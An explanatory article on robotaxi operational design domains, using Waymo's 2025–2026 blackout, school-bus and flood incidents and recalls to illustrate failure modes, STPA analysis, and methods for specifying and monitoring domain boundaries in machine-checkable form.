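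Even if the company suspended its service at this point and no car made another request, the centre would still need 100 minutes to answer the 200 requests already waiting. A similar backlog could be one reason the city received so many reports in the two hours after Waymo suspended its service, but Waymo has not published the length of its queue.

Waymo's update is meant to reduce the number of requests. If information about the blackout allowed the hypothetical cars to request a check at only one signal in 40, they would make 60 requests an hour, half of what the centre can handle. But the cars would then cross more dark junctions without a human check. Neither Waymo's filing nor its blog post gives the share of requests in which the assistant told the car to stay put, so outsiders cannot tell how much safety those checks provided.

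### When one cause disables the backup as well

When a robotaxi cannot proceed, a remote assistant can advise it, emergency workers can call the company's hotline, and a crew can collect it. If these backups failed independently, they would rarely all be unavailable at once.

Take another invented example, in which a car needs at least one of two services, and each is down 0.1% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that both are down at a given moment is

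0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

or one in a million, which comes to about 32 seconds a year. Now suppose that half of each service's downtime comes from a shared cause, such as a power cut that disables both. The shared cause alone takes out both services 0.05% of the time. The other failures will occasionally coincide too, but this adds almost nothing. The joint failure is now about 500 times as likely, and the car has neither service for more than four hours a year.

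Each service is as reliable as before, so the company could not detect the difference from separate records of their downtime. Adding a third service would not help much if the same power cut disabled it. The company would have to remove the shared cause, for example by giving one service its own power supply.

The San Francisco outage was worse than the case in this calculation in one respect, because it increased the need for help while making help harder to get. Emergency dispatchers received about 40% more calls than on an average day, and the fire department received 58% more, mostly for reasons unrelated to robotaxis. At the March hearing, Waymo said the surge in assistance requests had also slowed answers on its emergency hotline, so the city's channel for reporting a stuck car failed at about the same time as the car's channel for getting advice.

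Locating remote assistants far from a blackout protects the service only partly. At least some of Waymo's assistants work far from California, including one in Michigan who took part in a school-bus incident a few weeks after the blackout. A power cut in San Francisco would not affect the power at an office in Michigan, but the requests it caused could still fill that office's queue. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road-safety regulator, has called for federal rules requiring backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. A backup centre would add staff, but it would also need a connection to the cars that does not fail along with the usual one.

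The retrieval crews failed in a similar way on 4 July 2026. After a fireworks show at the Golden Gate Bridge, several robotaxis stalled in traffic lanes, and some reportedly ran out of battery. According to city officials cited in CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week*, tow trucks took hours to reach the cars because they were stuck in the same congestion. Marking the region as blacked out would not have helped, because a blackout had not caused the congestion.

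### Finding the dependency with STPA

Many safety analyses look for parts that may break. They would have had trouble with the San Francisco outage, because Waymo's account mentions no broken part in any car. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, also looks for danger in how working parts control one another. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes STPA as a way to cover both malfunctions and hazards that arise without one.

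Analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent, such as a delayed ambulance. They then diagram the human and automatic controllers, showing the commands each one gives and the feedback it receives. For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous to give it, omit it, give it too early or too late, or continue it for the wrong length of time. Each dangerous case is called an unsafe control action. The analysts work out the causal scenarios that could lead to it and write safety constraints to prevent it.

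The table applies these steps to the dark-signal case as an illustration.

| Controller | Unsafe control action | Causal scenario | Safety constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Does not proceed, and blocks an ambulance | It waits for an answer and has no information about the queue | The car must clear the road if no answer comes within a set time |
| Remote assistant | Confirms too late | Requests exceed capacity, and nothing shows which cars are blocking others | The centre must deal first with the cars that obstruct the most traffic |
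| Operations manager | Suspends the service too late | Nobody receives a fleet-wide count of requests about dark signals | A rise in such requests must trigger an alert |
| Emergency dispatcher | Cannot get a stalled car moved | The surge that delays the assistants also delays the hotline | The hotline must have staff whom other requests cannot occupy |

Waymo's new alert is a version of the constraint in the third row. This constraint is harder for the car to meet, because clearing the road may mean entering the junction the car was unsure about, and stopping in a traffic lane is a questionable fallback.

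Analysts using STPA find these dependencies only if they include the assistants, the managers and the city in the diagram. If they looked only at the car, they could conclude that waiting for confirmation is always the cautious choice. STPA also does not show how many assistants are enough. That requires a calculation like the one for the invented queue, but with real figures.

Such a table is easier to fill in after the event, but Smith and Matthew Wansley, a law professor at Cardozo, had already called for emergency planning that accounted for lost communications and overwhelmed remote assistants. Wansley and other academics have also proposed that regulators test companies with simulated emergencies. Cummings told Axios that a blackout was not rare, since "California loses power all the time".

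### School buses: failures inside the domain

Waymo's cars have also repeatedly driven past stopped school buses in ordinary conditions. In Texas, drivers must stop and stay stopped when a school bus stops to load or unload children and shows its stop signals. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo later identified this as the first known case of a software defect, which it described in the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

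The cars have a feature that stops them from holding up priority vehicles, including buses. It had caused no known problems of this kind until mid-September, when most of the fleet received a software release that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car yielding to a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to make room. The bus was an adjacent system, but it was working normally and the car had already responded to it. The error was in how the car's software balanced the rule to yield to a school bus against the rule not to hold one up.

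NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and the agency thought similar incidents had probably already happened. Waymo installed a fix in all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the defect and no collisions.

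Blad (2026) reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that the Austin school district had documented 23 incidents by late January, some of them after the recall, and that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine.

One of the later cases in Austin had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. On the morning of 12 January, in daylight and clear weather on a dry road, a Waymo car with nobody inside stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car then queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

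Here the remote assistance service had spare capacity but gave the wrong answer. Neither a count of waiting requests nor a check of the road type, weather and location against the ODD would have revealed the problem. The car had stopped correctly by itself and broke the law only after it requested help. Anyone who relies on remote confirmation as a safeguard therefore needs to know how often the answers are right, as well as how quickly they arrive.

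In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether Waymo's software fix for school bus incidents was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo reported that the fix was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The agency closed its earlier investigation in favour of the new one, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

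The correction may have made incidents rarer even though most of them happened after it, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months and the period since then is close to a year. To judge the correction's effect, NHTSA would need the number of incidents per encounter with a stopped school bus, before and after. It would also have to separate incidents in which the car misjudged the situation from those in which it received a wrong answer, because a software correction for the first problem would not fix the second.

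The NTSB is still investigating the Austin incidents. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reported that the agency had added one from 25 March. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman expected the final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation opened in January 2026, so it may not appear until early 2028.

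## How do changing conditions carry a system out of its domain?

The cars that stopped in San Francisco's blackout and those that drove past school buses in Austin had not clearly left their ODD. But changing conditions can take a car outside its ODD even when it is on its usual route and every part is working. The change can be sudden or gradual, combine several conditions, or involve a feature that nobody listed in the ODD.

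A flash flood can suddenly take a self-driving car out of its operational design domain. On 20 May 2026, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). An empty Waymo car got stuck in the water before the National Weather Service issued any flash-flood alert.

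Snow often arrives gradually. Waymo launched in Denver in September 2026 but was still testing its cars in snow two months later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Suppose its approved conditions there exclude snow. On a cold evening, rain may turn to sleet and then snow, as in Hawkins and colleagues' example of a farm robot. Conditions change so little from one minute to the next that software designed to detect abrupt changes will miss the shift.

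Speed, darkness and fog can cross the boundary in combination even if the ODD permits each of them alone. In an invented example, a car may drive at up to 40 mph, at night and in fog. It detects an unlit object at 60 metres in darkness, 55 metres in fog, and 35 metres in fog at night. Its stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/2a,

where v is the speed, t is the delay before the car brakes, and a is the deceleration. With a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the car needs about 41 metres to stop from 40 mph and 18 metres from 25 mph. It can stop in time at 40 mph in darkness, at 40 mph in fog, and at 25 mph in fog at night. It hits the object only at 40 mph in fog at night, which a list with a separate limit for each condition would allow.

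A list of operating conditions may well omit a burst water main, which can flood a street on a dry day, when neither the rainfall nor the forecast gives any reason to stop driving. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution asked Waymo how a car would respond to such a flood, and the company did not answer.

### The San Antonio flood

Floodwater stranded an empty Waymo car in San Antonio in early April 2026, and a more serious incident followed about two weeks later (Texas Public Radio, *Waymo set to return to San Antonio after flood incidents paused service*, 2026). On 20 April, the city's airport recorded 4.42 inches of rain (KSAT, *Waymo temporarily pauses San Antonio operations after vehicle entered flooded road*, 2026). Another empty Waymo car entered a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit, and the water swept it into Salado Creek. Nobody was hurt (Navarro and Clayton, *Waymo recalls almost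 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio*, 2026).

Waymo's safety board decided on 24 April to recall 3,791 vehicles with the fifth and sixth generations of its driving system. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo had to submit to the regulator, NHTSA, a car on "higher speed roadways" might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that it might be unable to cross. Waymo estimated that all the recalled vehicles had this defect. The report's chronology begins on 20 April and does not mention the earlier stranding.

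Accounts of the dates differ. FOX 4's *Waymo temporarily suspends San Antonio operations after vehicle swept away by floodwaters* (2026) put the accident on Tuesday, but Waymo's filing confirms that it happened on Monday. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) gave the filing date as 30 April. NHTSA's letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), dates the filing to 1 May, and the published form has a submission date of 6 May.

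### The car had detected the water

Waymo told NHTSA that the San Antonio car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed", so the software had evidence of the danger before the car entered the water.

Its perception may still have been incomplete, because detecting the surface of the water is easier than measuring its depth. Glen Chou of Georgia Tech told WSB-TV (*Waymo pauses service in another state after Atlanta flooding issue*, 2026) that cars typically struggle to estimate a puddle's depth precisely. Heavy rain can also scatter the light from a car's laser sensors. Waymo (2022) had written that wet roads create reflections in camera images and that droplets can foul the sensors.

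The software may have failed at comprehension, wrongly concluding that the car could cross despite having enough evidence that the water was too deep. The response may also have been at fault, if the software correctly judged the water to be dangerous but had a rule to slow down when it should have stopped. Waymo's description of the defect, in which a car slows "in response to" a potentially impassable lane, suggests that the response was at least part of the problem, but the company left the form's field for the cause blank.

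A simple calculation shows how a system could slow for water that it has already classed as possibly too deep. Let p be the probability that the water is too deep, L the harm from entering deep water, and C the harm from an unnecessary stop. If entering shallow water does no harm and stopping always prevents the loss, the car should stop when

pL > (1 − p)C.

If L is 1,000 times C, the car should stop when p is above about 0.1%. If a stop on a fast road is 20 times as harmful, because another vehicle may hit the car from behind, the threshold rises to about 2%. Developers who overestimate the danger of stopping, or underestimate the danger of the water, will set the threshold too high. Waymo has not said that its software works this way, but such a trade-off could explain why the defect affected only faster roads.

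Better flood detection might help by making p more accurate, but it would not correct a threshold that was too high. The car would still enter the water whenever p was below the threshold.

### Waymo's interim remedy

On the day of the accident, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive. It told NHTSA that it had tightened weather-related controls and changed the cars' maps to narrow their "approved scope of operation" (in effect, their ODD), excluding more of the conditions in which a car was likely to encounter a flooded, higher-speed road. All the affected vehicles received these changes on 20 April, while Waymo was still developing a final remedy.

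The new boundary therefore excluded conditions that made a flood likely, such as heavy rain near a road that tends to flood. This let Waymo reduce the risk within hours, without first correcting how its cars responded to water. But the restriction could help only if Waymo or the car received a sign of danger before the car reached the flood.

### Atlanta: a flood before the alert

The car that got stuck in Atlanta on 20 May almost certainly had the interim remedy. Waymo had told NHTSA earlier in May that every affected vehicle received it on 20 April and that newly produced vehicles also used the latest operating limits. It also told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that "mitigations around flooding" were in place after the recall.

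The storm developed too quickly for those limits to help. The car got stuck before any official alert and before any of Waymo's own operational triggers could take effect, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*. Waymo said such alerts were only one input to its weather monitoring, but the other inputs evidently did not keep the car off the flooded road.

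The interim remedy consisted of weather controls and map changes, so it offered little protection once the car reached the water. It is unclear whether this was another case of the defect covered by the recall, because the recall concerned only faster roads and the car was on North Avenue in midtown Atlanta.

Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, had a similar experience in another Waymo car. Her commute, which normally took 20 minutes, took two and a half hours. The car got stuck three times, first while trying to pull over for safety into a flooded church car park. She told WSB-TV that after it got out of one pool, it hit another without slowing as much as she expected. Waymo eventually sent a human driver to take her home.

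Waymo suspended its Atlanta service and then, with more storms forecast, its services in Austin, Dallas and Houston. San Antonio had been without passenger service since April. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) also listed Nashville among the suspended cities and reported that Waymo was operating normally in its other markets. CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) later said that Waymo had withdrawn all 3,791 vehicles nationwide, but that figure appears to be the number of vehicles recalled, not the number that stopped running.

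### The final remedy and the November floods

In its letter of 11 May, NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy. No such report appears to have been public by late November.

Waymo changed its software during the summer. When passenger service returned to San Antonio in September, CultureMap San Antonio reported that the cars could detect floodwater better and adjust their navigation, and that Waymo's alerts now responded quickly to heavy rain. These changes may be the final remedy or part of it. But without an amended report, outsiders cannot tell whether a car will now stop when it cannot reliably estimate the depth of water on a 40 mph road. NHTSA has asked whether Waymo's school-bus fix worked, but it does not appear to have opened a similar query about floods.

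Floods stranded Waymo's cars again on 18 November, this time in San Francisco. Downtown received 2.31 inches of rain, the most for that date since 1918, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Waymo had followed the storm for hours and taken some cars off the road before it suspended service shortly after 11 am. Even so, Mayor Lurie counted at least five cars stranded on flooded streets.

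Some of these cars failed differently from the one in San Antonio. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) described cars that blocked junctions because they seemed unable or unwilling to drive through water. One stopped at Oak and Cole streets in the least flooded lane, which other drivers needed. Another stopped at a flooded junction with a passenger, Amy Gutiérrez, inside. Waymo's staff moved it remotely to the right-hand lane after half an hour of failed attempts.

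Stopping may be an improvement, because a car that stops is less likely to end up in a creek. But it does not prove that Waymo has corrected the defect, which concerned faster roads. Another car became disabled in a flooded section of Bayshore Boulevard and may have entered water that was too deep.

Waymo suspended its Bay Area service again at 4 am on Monday 23 November, this time before the storms arrived. Forecasters expected heavy rain and the year's highest tides that week. The company gave no date for resuming service, but said it would do so gradually as the weather improved.

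### What a narrower domain achieves and costs

Parking the fleet keeps cars from driving into a flood or blocking an ambulance on a flooded street. Operators can apply such a restriction quickly, as Waymo did on 20 April, and it works even when engineers do not yet know why a car failed. But it reduces the time that cars spend in dangerous conditions only if a forecast, map or sensor reveals the danger early enough.

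Forecasts can give hours of warning, but they are uncertain and cover wide areas. In Atlanta, the official alert came too late. A map can mark a low-lying road that often floods, which lets a company keep its cars off that road while still serving the rest of the city, but an ordinary map does not show that a water main has burst or that leaves have blocked a drain. A sensor can detect water from any cause, but only at close range, when the car may have nowhere good to stop.

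The drawbacks of relying on forecasts depend on how cautious the company is. In this invented example, some of a city's roads flood during 20 hours of the year, and the company can choose between two rules for suspending its service.

| Rule | Hours suspended | Flooded hours avoided | Flooded hours still in service | Hours suspended without a flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never suspend | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
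| Suspend on a flash-flood warning | 200 | 16 | 4 | 184 |
| Suspend on any forecast of heavy rain | 600 | 19 | 1 | 581 |

Under the flash-flood rule, the company loses 11.5 flood-free hours of service for each flooded hour it avoids. Under the stricter rule, it loses another 397 flood-free hours and avoids only three more flooded ones, or about 132 for each. Even then, the cars are in service during one flooded hour, so they still need a safe response to water. Most streets may be passable during flooded hours, so a company that suspends service across the whole city also loses safe trips on those streets.

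Waymo had used the first kind of rule before the San Antonio accident. Days after the San Francisco power failure in December 2025, it suspended all Bay Area rides because of a flash-flood warning, Futurism reported. The suspension on 23 November was closer to the second kind. The day before, Mayor Lurie had advised residents to use Monday for errands and holiday travel, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Waymo stopped service before dawn on Monday. However, forecasters expected some flooding at high tide from that day, and Waymo also wanted to keep roads clear for emergency crews.

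San Antonio's passengers lost the service for almost five months. Much of that time must have been dry, and the cars might have driven then without trouble. Some people who would have taken a Waymo in a storm may also have driven themselves, so a suspension that reliably reduces Waymo's exposure to floods may not reduce the city's as much.

Restricting the domain can also slow the development of a lasting fix, because cars parked during heavy rain collect no data on how the new software handles it. Waymo partly avoided this problem in San Antonio by running cars without passengers before it reopened the service. It had resumed driving without passengers there by mid-May, according to Transport Topics (2026). Testing with empty cars protects passengers, but a car that loses control in the water can still block a road or hit someone.

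A limit on road type is easier to apply than a limit on flooded roads. On 17 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after incidents involving construction zones and emergency vehicles, and Waymo then withdrew from freeways in every state. Freeways are already on the map, so the cars can plan routes that avoid them. A road can flood after the car has planned its route, so a limit on flooded roads also requires checks during the trip.

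## How is the boundary specified so that a machine can check it?

A car can check for a flooded road only if somebody has defined "flooded" in terms of things the car can measure, and the same applies to every other limit in an ODD. Early in a project, a developer might write that a car "operates in light rain on urban roads". Colleagues would roughly understand this, but no program could use it to decide whether the car is inside its ODD.

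### From a sentence to a formula

Taken literally, the sentence excludes dry weather, which the developer surely did not intend. "Urban" might mean streets with a low speed limit, or it might mean every street inside the city's borders, including a fast ring road. The sentence also gives no maximum speed.

The developer therefore has to choose attributes, decide how to measure each one, and set limits. The limits in this example are invented.

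| Attribute | How the car measures it | Permitted values |
|---|---|---|
| Road type | Label in the car's map: urban, rural or motorway | Urban |
| Rain rate, r | Millimetres per hour, averaged over the last five minutes | 0 to 2 |
| Speed, v | Kilometres per hour | 0 to 50 |
| Dark | True if the light sensor reads below 50 lux | True or false |

The averaging time matters as well as the limit. If rain suddenly starts falling at 12 millimetres per hour after a dry spell, the five-minute average takes 50 seconds to pass the limit of 2 millimetres per hour. A one-minute average would take only 10 seconds, but it would also react more to spray from a passing lorry.

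As in the earlier example of fog at night, separate limits would allow a dangerous combination, so the developer adds a rule that the car may not exceed 30 km/h when it is both dark and raining. With ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the whole specification is

(road = urban) ∧ (r ≤ 2) ∧ (v ≤ 50) ∧ ¬(dark ∧ r > 0 ∧ v > 30).

A program can now evaluate any scene for which it has the four values. In both scenes below, the car is on an urban street at night, in rain of 1.2 millimetres per hour.

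| Part of the formula | Car at 28 km/h | Car at 42 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| road = urban | True | True |
| r ≤ 2 | True | True |
| v ≤ 50 | True | True |
| ¬(dark ∧ r > 0 ∧ v > 30) | True | False |
| Whole formula | True: inside the ODD | False: outside the ODD |

The faster car meets every limit on individual attributes but is outside its ODD only because of their combination. It can get back inside by slowing down, which would not help if the road type were wrong.

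### What the formula defines

Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, gives a general definition of such specifications. Each attribute has a set of possible values, D. The operational domain, OD, contains every combination of those values:

OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ.

This is a broader use of "operational domain" than the conditions a system actually meets. Shakeri calls the combination at the car's present time and place the current operational domain, or COD. A specification consists of statements that compare an attribute with a value, joined by "and" and "not". The ODD is the set of combinations for which the specification is true, so monitoring the boundary means checking whether

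Spec(COD) = true.

Shakeri's example is a system designed for motorways without pedestrians, at speeds up to 60 km/h. If the road can be a motorway, regional or rural, and pedestrians can be present or absent, there are six combinations, and the ODD contains one of them. Speed can take any value in a range, so adding it makes the ODD infinite, but the specification still has only three statements. Shakeri therefore distinguishes the ODD from its specification, although engineers often use the two terms interchangeably.

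Even in this small example, the wording and the formula differ for a car travelling at exactly 60 km/h. The wording includes that car because it allows speeds "up to" 60 km/h, but the formula requires a speed below 60. The difference is harmless here, but a program would apply whichever version the developer typed.

Shakeri leaves conditional and time-dependent statements to later work. Simple conditional rules already fit his grammar, since "if it is dark and raining, drive at 30 or less" is equivalent to the last part of the formula above. Rules about duration are harder to express because each of his statements refers to a single moment. J3016's motorway feature, for example, may keep driving past a short stretch of faded lane lines but not a long one. A developer can handle such a rule by including the duration in an attribute, as the five-minute rain average does.

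### OpenODD

A car maker, a simulation company and a regulator can exchange such specifications only if their software reads the same format. ASAM (2025), an association that writes standards for automotive software and testing, published OpenODD as a common format. The project began in August 2022, and ASAM lists version 1.0.0, released on 3 April 2025, as current.

OpenODD's central data model does not depend on any particular technology. Developers can write an ODD as a spreadsheet, in YAML (a plain-text format for structured data) or in ASAM's language for describing test scenarios, and convert between them. Rules define which conditions the ODD includes or excludes. The same model can describe the current and target domains, so software could compare a planned route with the ODD before any car drives it.

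In an earlier concept paper, ASAM wanted the format to be measurable and verifiable as well as readable. A file format cannot guarantee that a particular car can measure or verify the conditions listed in the file. A developer can list cobblestones as a permitted surface in a valid file even if none of the car's sensors can reliably tell cobblestones from concrete.

### Turning an ODD into running checks

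Torens, Gupta and colleagues give the cobblestone example in *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, where they generate checks automatically from an ODD. Their group, led from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), used a drone as a stand-in for an air taxi. An onboard neural network checked the landing spot for people. Its training images came from heights of 20 to 50 metres, since people look too small from higher up and too large from lower down. The ODD therefore had the same height range, along with limits on speed, pitch and roll. These limits apply to the network, so the drone may be able to fly safely outside them as long as nothing relies on the network's output.

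An engineer first enters the attributes and limits in a graphical tool, which exports them as a YAML file. A second program translates the file into RTLola, a language for monitoring streams of data. Each limit becomes a "trigger", a condition that counts as a violation when it is true. A maximum height, for instance, becomes a line such as

trigger alt > 230.0

The file can also contain warning limits. For the drone these were 25 and 45 metres, 5 metres inside the real ones.

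The maximum in that line is 230 because the drone's log recorded height above sea level, while the ODD gave height above the ground. The published triggers run from 200 to 230 metres, which is consistent with ground 180 metres above sea level. The log also used millimetres. Somebody had to match each attribute to the right column of the log by hand and correct the unit and the offset.

A mistake in the unit would be obvious, because a height of 210,000 would set off the trigger immediately, but a wrong offset could go unnoticed. If the team took the same triggers to an airfield 100 metres above sea level, the monitor would accept heights of 100 to 130 metres above the ground, where the network had never been shown a person. Torens and colleagues suggest treating the first height in each log as zero, which would solve the problem as long as the drone takes off from about the same level as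 the landing spot.

The team ran the triggers on logs from real drone flights, where the monitor reported a breach of the height limit. They also simulated a Boeing 737 and changed the autopilot's targets to push it out of its ODD. These tests show that the translation works for simple limits on quantities the aircraft already records. All the tests used finished logs, although RTLola can also run on board.

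Weather is harder to specify. Torens and colleagues point to an existing ODD language in which developers can define a concept through measurements. In their example, rain counts as light when the droplet size is below 1 and the rain rate is below 2. The example omits the units, so a programmer would have to ask whether the 2 means millimetres per hour.

### Deriving the boundary from recorded data

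Experts can usually set sensible limits for each attribute, but they may not know which combinations are realistic. An aircraft may fly at a certain height and at a certain speed but never at both together, and a list of ranges would still allow that combination. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* avoids this by building the ODD around conditions a system has already recorded.

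Each recorded condition xᵢ becomes an anchor. For any new condition x, the anchor gives a score between 0 and 1 that falls with distance:

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ (x − xᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (x − xᵢ)).

The matrix Σᵢ controls how far the anchor's influence reaches. The method sets it from the distance to the nearest other anchor, so anchors in well-covered areas reach further than isolated ones. A second formula combines the scores:

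α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x))(1 − α₂(x)) … (1 − αₙ(x)).

The condition is inside the ODD if α(x) reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, for example, one anchor with a score of 0.6 would not be enough, but two such anchors would be, because they give 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84.

Developers can also supply conditions they know are unacceptable. The program then shrinks the most influential anchors until each of those conditions scores low enough. To set the threshold, the developers hold back some acceptable records and choose what share of them they are willing to exclude wrongly. If they hold back 999 records and accept an error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 100th-lowest score. A future acceptable record then has at most a 10% chance of being excluded, provided that it comes from the same mix of conditions as the held-back records.

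The method was tested on artificial domains with known boundaries. When the domain consisted of two separate discs, the derived region and the true one overlapped in 86% of their combined area. The overlap was only 49% for the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the records, because it filled the gap between the discs. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the method wrongly accepted 86% of the points outside a five-dimensional domain. With thresholds set from held-back records, it rejected between 94% and nearly 100% of outside points in tests on three domains, one of them five-dimensional.

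The largest test used a planned collision-avoidance system for aircraft, with about 622,000 recorded states for its vertical part and 386,000 for its horizontal part. Experts had already defined the ODD, so the researchers could check the method's results against their definition. More than 99% of the conditions that the method accepted were inside the ODD. But at the threshold meant to exclude 10% of acceptable records, the method rejected 41% of the test conditions inside the ODD for the vertical part and 54% for the horizontal part. The 10% applies only to conditions like those already recorded, and many test conditions lay in large areas of the ODD that the records did not cover.

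Another test excluded situations where two aircraft were within 300 feet of each other vertically and no more than eight seconds from their closest approach. The convex hull still accepted 55% of new points from that region. The anchor method accepted 4%, which fell to 0.6% once it had examples of the excluded situations.

Compared with a list of ranges, this method captures combinations that nobody would have thought to write down, and its score can give a warning as conditions approach the boundary. But it depends heavily on the labels. Recorded conditions count as acceptable unless somebody marks them otherwise, so if a robotaxi company used all its driving logs without marking a car's trip through a flood, similar floods would become part of the ODD. People would also struggle to review a boundary defined by 622,000 anchors, though a computer may need fewer. Two random samples of 5,000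 anchors reproduced the vertical ODD almost as accurately as the full set.

### Adding how often each condition occurs

Neither a list of ranges nor a set of anchors shows how common each permitted condition is. These frequencies affect test results. The detector in the earlier example made more errors overall when more of the driving was at night. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) therefore adds a probability distribution to the ODD.

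The model starts with an ontology, a structured description of the things that can occur, their properties and their relationships. It divides each property into classes, such as calm, weak, moderate and strong for wind. Every possible scene belongs to one combination of classes, and each combination needs a probability. A railway model has far too many combinations for anyone to enter the probabilities by hand.

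Wiesbrock asks developers for two simpler kinds of information: how often each class occurs overall, which a weather service or railway institute may know, and how the properties depend on one another. An algorithm then looks for a joint distribution that fits both.

Suppose it is cold 30% of the time and snows 10% of the time. If the two were independent, it would snow in warm weather 7% of the time. A rule that snow requires cold gives a more sensible result:

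| | Snow | No snow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Warm | 0% | 70% | 70% |
| Total | 10% | 90% | 100% |

The totals match those the developer entered. If the developer had entered 5% for cold weather, no distribution could satisfy the rule, which would reveal a mistake in the figures. For looser relationships, such as that between temperature and time of day, the developer draws an approximate curve and chooses how much the values may scatter around it. The algorithm keeps the distribution as close to that curve as the totals allow.

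Testers can then draw scenes in realistic proportions and calculate how many they need. Let p₀ be the highest acceptable failure rate and p the rate they expect. The number of tests is at least

n = (z₁√(p(1 − p)) + z₂√(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p − p₀)²,

where z₁ and z₂ depend on the accepted risks of wrongly failing a good system and wrongly passing a bad one. If both risks are 5%, each z is about 1.645. For a limit of one failure in 1,000 and an expected rate of half that, the testers need about 31,500 scenes. For a limit of one in a million, they need about 31.5 million, so they would have to rely heavily on simulation.

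The AI-LOK research project used a rudimentary model of this kind to generate railway scenes and prototype tests for an object detector. The project showed that such a model can be built and scenes sampled from it, but it did not show that the model's probabilities match those of a real railway. Wiesbrock assumes that the ontology covers the whole ODD and that the frequencies suit the place of use. National weather averages, for example, could be wrong for a mountain line. He also wants each class to be narrow enough that the detector fails equally often throughout it, but admits that developers can hardly achieve this systematically.

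The probabilities also do not define a boundary. A permitted scene that occurs once in 100,000 trips is still inside the ODD, so a monitor that rejected it for being rare would be applying a limit other than the ODD's.

### Putting adjacent systems into the specification

An attribute can describe something outside the car, such as the backlog of remote-assistance requests in the San Francisco power failure. Connectivity alone would not capture this, so a developer could add the expected wait for an answer:

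w = B/μ,

where B is the number of requests waiting and μ is the rate at which staff answer them.

The assistance centre in the earlier invented example received 240 requests an hour and answered 120, or two a minute. If the ODD required w to be no more than two minutes, at most four requests could be waiting. The queue would reach four after about two minutes, long before half the fleet was stuck. The ratio of incoming requests to answers would give an earlier warning, because it would be 2 before a queue had formed.

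The car has to get these figures from the centre, and a figure received before the connection failed may still look fine. The specification therefore also needs a limit on the age of the message:

(w ≤ 120 seconds) ∧ (age of message ≤ 10 seconds).

A developer can set similar limits for other adjacent systems, such as a maximum delay for the mobile network, a maximum age for the map or a minimum charge for the backup battery. But a limit on a shared service can put every car outside its ODD at the same moment. If 400 cars then stopped where they were, they would cause the kind of traffic jam that the limit was meant to prevent. The limit is useful only if each car can still move out of traffic without help from that service.

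Current standards allow such attributes but do little to require them. The ISO taxonomy lists connectivity but does not include requirements for monitoring it. The aviation model by Torens and colleagues, which follows the ISO scheme, includes the type of communication link and the positioning system. A company could use the OpenODD format to describe the capacity of its assistance centre, but no current standard appears to require this.

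### Conditions that nobody listed

No developer can list everything that might happen on a road, so all three methods are incomplete. The formula at the start of this section contains nothing about standing water, fallen power cables or a parade, and adding those three would still leave others out. The anchors contain only the quantities that somebody chose to record, and the probability model covers only what is in its ontology.

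One reply is that a specification need not name every danger if it excludes whatever it does not explicitly permit. Shakeri starts from the opposite rule, which he calls the permissive assumption, that an attribute the specification does not mention may take any value. He notes that developers could choose stricter rules. A stricter rule seems safer, because an unforeseen condition would then stop the car instead of going unchecked.

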